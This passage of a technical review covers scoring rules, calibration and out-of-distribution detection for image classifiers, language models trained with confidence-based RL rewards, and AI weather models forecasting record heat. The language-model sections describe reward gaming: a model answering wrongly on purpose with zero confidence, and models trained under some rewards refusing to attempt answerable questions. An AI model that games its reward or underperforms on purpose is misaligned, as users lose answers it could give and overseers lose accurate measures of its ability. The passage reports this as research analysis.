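### The best detector depends on the training recipe

How well a detection score works depends heavily on how the network was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) took 56 networks with the same architecture, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, and tested each with 21 detectors on eight collections of unfamiliar images. The type of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. After accounting for the average quality of each network and each detector, the combination of the two explained another 21%, far more than either average did. When the researchers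 left out near-OOD images, which were hard for every detector, the combination's share rose to 33%.

The recipes differed in many ways besides the loss, including data augmentation, training length and defences against adversarial images, so these figures don't measure the effect of the loss. But they are a good reason to test each loss with several detectors.

The study also tested the common belief that more accurate classifiers are better detectors. Detection tended to improve with accuracy up to the standard network's 76%, then got slightly worse. Krumpl and colleagues link the decline to strong regularisation, which compresses the features and narrows the range of the networks' highest scores, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

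Label smoothing, which the study lists among modern training techniques, could plausibly contribute to this. It gives every clear picture the same target, such as 91% with ten classes, which encourages the highest scores to bunch together. That would make a detector less effective if it relies on familiar pictures having unusually high scores. A technique that curbs overconfidence would then be making detection worse, but the study didn't vary label smoothing on its own.

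The study also found that the highest class probability separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 91%, but from misclassified familiar ones with an AUROC of only 68%. Much of its apparent ability to detect unfamiliar images therefore comes from detecting images that are hard to classify. For GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, both figures were 90%. GRAM was no better than guessing at finding the classifier's mistakes, as expected of a detector that responds only to unfamiliarity.

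### Adding a Brier score to a language model's reward

Language models allow a comparison that ordinary classifiers don't, because developers often train them first with a proper score and then without one. Pre-training uses cross-entropy on the next word. The later stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. This resembles training a network to make point predictions.

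Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the model to state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer, and changed the reward to

1{correct} − (q − 1{correct})²,

where 1{correct} is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
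|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the model's probability of being correct. With the correctness reward alone, the average would be 0.60 in every row, so training would not encourage accurate confidence.

If an answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero when q = p, and p² is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The model therefore earns the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating p as its confidence.

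This needed a proof because the model influences the event that it forecasts. It can write an answer that is certain to be wrong and state a confidence of 0, which is a perfect forecast. Under this reward, doing so earns 0, while an honest attempt with probability p of being correct earns p² on average, which is never less. Later experiments showed that some other proper scores don't prevent this exploit.

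### Calibration on tasks outside the training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They tested the model on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Here the AUROC measures how well the model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. ECE ranges from 0 to 1.

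| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, ECE | Other tasks, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, then a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
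| Correctness and log score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 | 0.67 |

Adding a proper score more than halved the calibration error on tasks outside the training, without reducing accuracy. This is some of the clearest evidence that training with a scoring rule can improve robustness. The Brier and log scores gave the same expected calibration error on these tasks, so using a scoring rule mattered much more there than which one was used.

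Most of the gain came from the reward, but part of it came from the prompt, since only the models trained with a scoring rule had learned to write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model for the same analysis, its ECE on other tasks fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. When they told the Brier-trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.21 to 0.26.

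The average ECE of 0.21 is still seven times the ECE on HotpotQA, and it combines errors in opposite directions. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the Brier-trained model was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30. With accuracies this extreme, most of the error must be overconfidence on SimpleQA and underconfidence on CommonsenseQA. If all of it was, the model's average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. The model was more confident on the dataset where it was more accurate, but its confidence differed between the two by far less than its accuracy did.

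The correctness-trained model's stated confidence was 85% to 100% on almost every question. This happened to match its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, an easy dataset, so its ECE there was much lower, at 0.09.

Calibration can also improve on new tasks while accuracy falls. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on mathematics and tested it on other subjects. One version first learned from 500 examples of detailed uncertainty analysis. It had the lowest ECE on the other subjects, at 0.18 compared with 0.25 without this step, but its accuracy was 43.8% instead of 50.9%. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt warning against this raised the accuracy to 49.8%.

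### When a proper score teaches a model to fail

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards can encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0 under all four rewards below, so an honest attempt is the better choice only when it earns more than 0.

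| Reward | Average for an honest attempt | Trying pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier | p² | 0% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | p(2p − 1) | 50% |
| Correctness minus log score | p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) | 65% |
| Minus Brier alone | −p(1 − p) | Never |

All four rewards encourage the model to state its confidence honestly, but only some also encourage it to answer well.

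Tan's group then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on several datasets. The table shows its percentage accuracy on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, grouped by difficulty, and on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 32.3 | 53.1 |
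| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 31.2 | 51.1 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| Correctness minus log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
| Minus Brier alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Doubling the weight of the Brier score cut accuracy by about a sixth on the easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as you would expect if the model doesn't attempt questions it has less than a 50% chance of getting right. Some of the models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might prefer "Unknown" to a wrong guess on a hard question, but not on the easy mathematics problems, where the model could have been right about half the time.

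Models don't always learn to respond to the incentive that the theory describes. Accuracy on the hard BigMath problems barely changed with the doubled Brier score, although the model was unlikely to solve most of them. Damani's larger model also kept most of its accuracy on HotpotQA with the log score. But in an artificial guessing game where the best answer was usually wrong, the log score led the same kind of model to give an invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy was zero.

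The log score and the Brier score have the same minimum for a network that forecasts an outcome it can't affect, but when a model also chooses the answer, the size of the penalty matters too. Tan and colleagues found that limiting the stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 and scaling down the log score removes the incentive. In their experiments, accuracy with the scaled-down log score stayed close to accuracy with the correctness reward.

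### Lower confidence or better judgement?

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) retrained Damani's method as a baseline to improve on. They trained on mathematics and tested on six datasets of factual questions and complex reasoning. For Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the correctness reward with Damani's reward lowered the ECE on these tasks from 0.50 to 0.20, but raised the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones only from 0.50 to 0.54.

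Together, these figures suggest that the model mainly learned to be less confident overall. A model that is right 46% of the time could state 46% confidence for every question and have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.50. Damani's reward did better with the newer Qwen3-8B, raising AUROC from 0.55 to 0.66.

In Lee and Lee's own method, the model also gives a second confidence, r, in its reasoning. The reward falls with the squared difference between the two confidences if the answer is right, and with r² if it is wrong. The method lowered the ECE to 0.16 on Qwen2.5-7B, while the AUROC stayed at 0.54.

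The combined reward is no longer proper for the confidence in the answer. If both penalties have a weight of λ, a model with probability p of being right gets the highest average reward by stating p / (1 + λp(1 − p)) instead of p. With λ = 0.5, a model with a 60% chance of being right should state 54%. As with focal loss, an improper objective can improve measured calibration by counteracting overconfidence. The penalty for wrong answers produced most of the gain. On its own, it gave an ECE of 0.15, compared with 0.21 for the other penalty alone.

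Lee and Lee also tested a separate model trained to judge whether the answers were right. Its AUROC was 0.72 on mathematics, the only kind of question it was trained on, but 0.51 on the other tasks, which is close to guessing.

### Confidence in an answer is not a test of novelty

The AUROC values in these language-model experiments measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. OOD detection requires separating familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, and a perfectly calibrated model could be bad at that. The Brier-trained model in *Beyond Binary Rewards* was right on 62% of HotpotQA questions, 91% of CommonsenseQA questions and 12% of SimpleQA questions. If it were perfectly calibrated, its average confidence on each dataset would match its accuracy. A detector that treats low confidence as a sign of novelty would then flag SimpleQA but rate CommonsenseQA as more familiar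 than HotpotQA, which the model was trained on.

That isn't a fault in the confidence, because a model that can answer a new kind of question should be confident. But a developer who wants to know when the model is being used outside the situations they tested needs a separate OOD detector, as with image classifiers.

Unfamiliar inputs are also harder to define for a language model. In these studies, a task is "out of distribution" if it was absent from reinforcement learning. The pre-training text probably included plenty of trivia and mathematics, so the shift is milder than the one from CIFAR-10 to house numbers. The results may not hold for questions unlike anything in that text.

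You could test whether the Brier term helps a model recognise new tasks by measuring how well feature distance separates HotpotQA from the other datasets in models trained with and without the term. This would not require new training because Damani and colleagues have released their models.

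## Results for weather models facing record-breaking heat

Weather forecasting is probably the largest practical test of training with CRPS. Every forecast can be checked within days and compared with those of strong physics-based models. The warming climate also keeps breaking local heat records, so AI models regularly have to forecast hotter weather than their training data contain for that place and month.

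Forecasters express uncertainty with an ensemble of forecasts, where each member describes one way the weather could develop. One network can produce all the members, whereas a deep ensemble consists of several networks. If 16 of 64 members put Paris above 38 °C, the forecast probability is 25%.

### How WeatherNext 2 produces its members

WeatherNext 2 is a global weather model from Google that produces an ensemble of 64 members. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced its design, the functional generative network (FGN). An FGN takes the two latest states of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later, which consists of about 87 million numbers. It then uses each prediction as input for the next and reaches 15 days in 60 steps.

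To represent uncertainty, the network receives 32 random numbers at every step, which adjust its internal layers in the same way all over the globe. It trains with the corrected CRPS formula for random draws, using two forecasts per example and averaging the loss over all locations, variables and heights.

The loss scores each location separately, so it would not penalise members that combine a hot London with a cool Paris, even if the two cities always warm up together. In practice, the members do show realistic relationships between locations. Alet and colleagues suggest that this is because all the variation has to come from the same 32 numbers, which makes it easiest for the network to vary the weather coherently. If so, this is another property that comes from the architecture and that the loss does not require.

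The second source of uncertainty is a deep ensemble. Alet and colleagues trained four networks from different starting weights, and each network produces a quarter of the members. They intend the random numbers to represent aleatoric uncertainty and the differences between the networks to represent epistemic uncertainty.

It isn't clear how much FGN gains from using four networks instead of one. A version with one network, using the same size and time step as Google's previous model, GenCast, had a CRPS 2.7% lower than GenCast's on average. Training this version on sequences of several steps increased the advantage to 4%, and the full model's advantage was 6.5%. But the full model also has larger networks and shorter time steps, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of having four networks. The researchers had to replace one of the original networks because it produced some unstable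 forecasts, which shows that networks trained in the same way can behave quite differently.

### The case that AI models fail on records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three leading AI models that each make a single forecast (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the single high-resolution physical forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. They defined a heat record as a temperature higher than any in the same grid cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017, according to ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which most AI weather models train. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land.

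Across all days, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times. For record-breaking temperatures, however, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models at nearly every lead time. The AI models made hot records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the temperature broke the record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble extrapolating and behave as if their predictions had a soft cap near the most extreme training values. They expect probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble because those models learn from the same data.

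### Why a good average looks bad on extreme days

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object to comparing the three AI models with HRES. The AI models are trained mainly with squared error, so they predict the mean of the possible outcomes. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, with no pull towards the mean.

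A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a physical forecast X and the outcome Y are both temperatures measured in standard deviations from the long-term average, and that both are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9. The best prediction of the mean of Y is then 0.9X.

| | Physical forecast, X | Predicted mean, 0.9X |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error (RMSE), all days | 0.45 | 0.44 |
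| Average forecast when the outcome is 4 | 3.60 | 3.24 |
| Typical error when the outcome is 4 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Average shortfall when the outcome is 5 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The predicted mean is slightly better overall but much worse on extreme days, and its shortfall grows in proportion to the outcome. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern, but this example involves no extrapolation. Both forecasts contain the same information, since one is a multiple of the other.

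The training periods are also evidence that extrapolation is not the full explanation. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test with an operational version of GraphCast fine-tuned on data from 2016 to 2021. Its training data therefore included the 2020 records it was tested on, but it still did worse than HRES on them.

However, the example doesn't explain all of the results. Zhang and colleagues also selected cases in which both operational GraphCast and HRES forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. In the example, the predicted mean would do better on such a test, because it is correct on average whatever its value, but HRES did better in the real test. HRES was also better at identifying which records would occur, even when the researchers varied how readily each model forecast one. Squared-error training therefore probably accounts for much of the gap on record days, but GraphCast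 may also have a real weakness.

### Scoring extremes without rewarding false alarms

Judging forecasts only on days when a record fell has another problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose the record is 38 °C, and in a certain weather pattern the temperature reaches 40 °C one time in ten and otherwise stays below 38 °C. An honest forecaster gives 40 °C a probability of 10%. An alarmist who always predicts 40 °C looks perfect if you check only the record days.

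The threshold-weighted CRPS solves this by scoring every day, but only the part of the distribution above a threshold t:

∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

This is the same as replacing every forecast and outcome below t with t, then computing the ordinary CRPS. With t = 38, the honest forecaster scores 1.62 on record days and 0.02 on other days, an average of 0.18. The alarmist scores 0 on record days and 2 on other days, an average of 1.80. The score is still proper, but not strictly proper, because it does not depend on how a forecast divides its probability below t.

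Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, used this score to compare the same three AI models with HRES. They first converted each single forecast into a distribution. For each location and lead time, their method finds the distributions with the lowest average CRPS, provided that a higher forecast never leads to a lower distribution. The distributions depend only on the order of the forecasts, so X and 0.9X from the example would get identical distributions and scores.

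In most settings, the AI models, especially GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in 2020. The ranking hardly changed as the thresholds rose to record levels. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding that HRES was better at identifying records. The grids may explain part of the disagreement, since Biegert's group used 1.5-degree cells, six times as wide as Zhang's, and wider cells smooth out local extremes. Biegert's group also fitted the distributions on the test data, so their scores measure how useful each model could be with ideal correction, which a forecaster working in advance wouldn't have.

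You can also turn a single-forecast model into a probabilistic one by running it from many slightly altered starting points. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues, 2026) did this with GraphCast, FuXi and a third model, using four ways of altering the starting point. The resulting 50-member ensembles narrowed the gap to the physics-based ensemble and to an AI model trained to be probabilistic, but didn't close it. Simple random noise worked about as well as more elaborate alterations, and the choice of model mattered more than the choice of alteration. This suggests that training a model to produce a distribution has a benefit that varying the inputs cannot provide, although the models also differed in architecture.

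### Probabilistic forecasts of the 2022 records

Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles with ensembles, which avoided the mismatch between a mean and a single simulation. They tested two AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on temperatures over land in 2022. WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, is a diffusion model. It learns to remove noise from weather maps, and it creates each forecast by starting from noise and removing it in repeated steps.

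The benchmark was ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 members, both raw and after a standard statistical correction. Using forecasts from 2018 and 2019, the correction fits a Gaussian for each location and lead time, with a mean and variance that depend on the ensemble's. The first three rows of the table are for forecasts 72 hours ahead, and the last row covers lead times from 12 to 120 hours.

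| | WeatherNext 2 (CRPS) | WeatherGen (diffusion) | Physics-based, corrected | Physics-based, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS improvement over raw, all days | 25% | 17% | 14% | – |
| Brier score improvement over raw, records | 24% | 21% | 14% | – |
| Records observed per record forecast | 0.97 | about 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Records hotter than every member | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |

Both AI models predicted records better than the physics-based ensemble and were nearly calibrated for them. Records happened 48% more often than the raw physics-based ensemble predicted. Even 12 hours ahead, all 50 of its members forecast temperatures below the one observed in London on 19 July 2022, whereas the AI models, especially WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near it.

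These results are good evidence that CRPS training can produce well-calibrated forecasts of extremes. Wessel and colleagues find this notable because CRPS penalises overconfidence relatively lightly. They add that the AI models may still have problems with extrapolation, but that any such problems don't currently make their forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physics-based ensemble.

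Newer versions of both kinds of model now exist. ECMWF has increased the resolution of its ensemble since 2022. Google's *Release notes* (2026) list a successor, WeatherNext 3, which launched in August and also uses live satellite images.

### How much of the improvement comes from CRPS?

WeatherGen, which was not trained with CRPS, had a Brier improvement of 21% on records, compared with 24% for WeatherNext 2. The three-point difference may have little to do with the loss, because WeatherNext 2 also has larger networks, uses four of them instead of one, and takes shorter time steps. In tests by Alet and colleagues, FGN was more useful than GenCast for decisions about extreme wind, but equally useful for extreme heat. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* reports that one simple design worked well with several kinds of probabilistic training, including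 diffusion. The evidence therefore favours training models to produce distributions, but does not favour CRPS over other ways of doing so.

The statistical correction achieved 14 of WeatherNext 2's 24 points without changing the weather model, so more than half of the raw ensemble's disadvantage on records came from errors that could be corrected using two years of past forecasts. But the corrected ensemble forecast about 39% more records than occurred. This excess helps explain why so few records were hotter than all of its members, and why that measure can't be used alone to rank forecasts.

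The advantage also depends on which dataset the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis, an estimate of the current weather that combines observations with a physical model. Both AI models had been fine-tuned on earlier years of this analysis. The analysis contained 795,818 record cases in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. When the researchers switched to ERA5, the AI models did worse than the physics-based ensemble on the Brier score for records at 72 hours, though they still did better at 84 hours. Their predicted spread also became much too small for their errors.

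Measurements from 5,778 weather stations offer a more independent test. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records at the stations by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. But 50–52% of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses are inevitable, because a forecast for a grid cell about 25 km wide can't capture everything that affects a single thermometer. Even so, the near-perfect calibration in the table applies to the kind of data the models trained on and doesn't extend to these station measurements.

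### Were the records outside the training data?

The test counts a 2022 temperature as a record if it was hotter than any at the same location between 1979 and 2017, but the AI models also trained on later years. For example, if a town's maximum in that period was 38 °C and it then reached 40 °C in 2019 and 39 °C in 2022, the 2022 temperature counts as a record. If a model was fine-tuned on 2019, however, its training data include a hotter day there.

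A more serious question is whether a model trained on the test year itself. WeatherGen's 2022 forecasts don't have this problem, because they come from a version fine-tuned only on data up to the start of that year. For WeatherNext 2, Alet and colleagues used 2022 to make design choices, including the decision to replace the unstable network. They then trained the final version on data that included 2022 and tested it on 2023. Google's public archive of WeatherNext 2 forecasts begins in 2022, and Alet and colleagues don't say which version produced that year's forecasts. If it was the final version, the model had trained on the records it was forecasting. Repeating the test on 2023 would avoid this problem.

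Even when a temperature exceeds everything in the training data, the input used to forecast it may be ordinary. For example, a model might forecast Tuesday's record from Saturday's weather, which may not have been unusual. The heat may also come from a familiar process, such as hot air moving north under high pressure, that is slightly stronger than before. The same network forecasts every location, so it may have learned about 40 °C from Madrid before having to forecast that temperature for London.

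Zhang and colleagues call a case out-of-distribution if at least one variable is outside its training range. The rule is clear but doesn't work well for inputs that describe the whole planet. Their 162,751 heat records occurred at 732 points in time, an average of 222 grid cells each time. By this rule, a few warm cells could make almost any map of the world's weather count as out-of-distribution, even if the rest of the map was ordinary.

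A stricter test would be to remove certain extremes from the training data, retrain the model and evaluate its forecasts of those extremes. Wessel and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind. Comparing versions trained with squared error, CRPS and diffusion would show whether the loss affects how well the model extrapolates.

### Calibrated wind, overconfident rain

*Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods more directly, though for ordinary rather than record-breaking weather. It describes HRRRCast, a US diffusion model that forecasts storms on a grid with 3 km spacing, and a separate model trained with CRPS using FGN's recipe of 32 shared random numbers and two forecasts per training example.

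They divided the spread of each ten-member ensemble by its typical error, which should give a ratio of about 1. The diffusion ensemble was too narrow for many variables. The CRPS-trained ensemble had a ratio closer to 1 for most variables at most lead times. But it was also overconfident about hourly rainfall and radar reflectivity (which indicates how intense a storm is), the variables that matter most for flood and storm warnings.

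Carpenter and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to calibrate forecasts of rare, extreme values. More than 90% of their training samples had little or no rain or storm activity, so even a proper score provides little information about the worst cases. They kept the diffusion model for their main system because it produces sharper, more coherent storms.

The result also limits what you can conclude from the heat records. Temperature varies smoothly, and a record is usually only slightly above the previous one, whereas a cloudburst can bring several times the usual rain. WeatherGen's temperature forecasts were well calibrated overall, so diffusion training doesn't always produce narrow ensembles. The effect of a loss on calibration seems to depend on the variable and the rest of the system.

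### Can the ensemble flag unfamiliar weather?

None of these studies measured OOD detection. A high forecast probability of a record is a useful warning about the outcome, but the model can produce it from inputs that closely resemble its training data.

The total spread of the ensemble members would probably be a poor detector of out-of-distribution inputs, because an ordinary autumn storm can have a wide range of possible tracks while a strong heatwave can be quite predictable. In Paris in July 2022, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were especially narrow at short lead times, although the temperature was above its 1979–2017 record. A detector based on spread could therefore flag the storm and miss the heatwave, even if both forecasts were excellent.

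Disagreement between WeatherNext 2's four networks is a more promising score, because it is meant to represent epistemic uncertainty. To test it, you could average the members from each network and check whether the four averages differ more on weather from outside the training distribution. The test would have to allow for differences due to chance. Alet and colleagues used 14 members per network in their evaluation. If the members within each network have a standard deviation of 2 °C, the four averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 °C even if the networks agreed perfectly.
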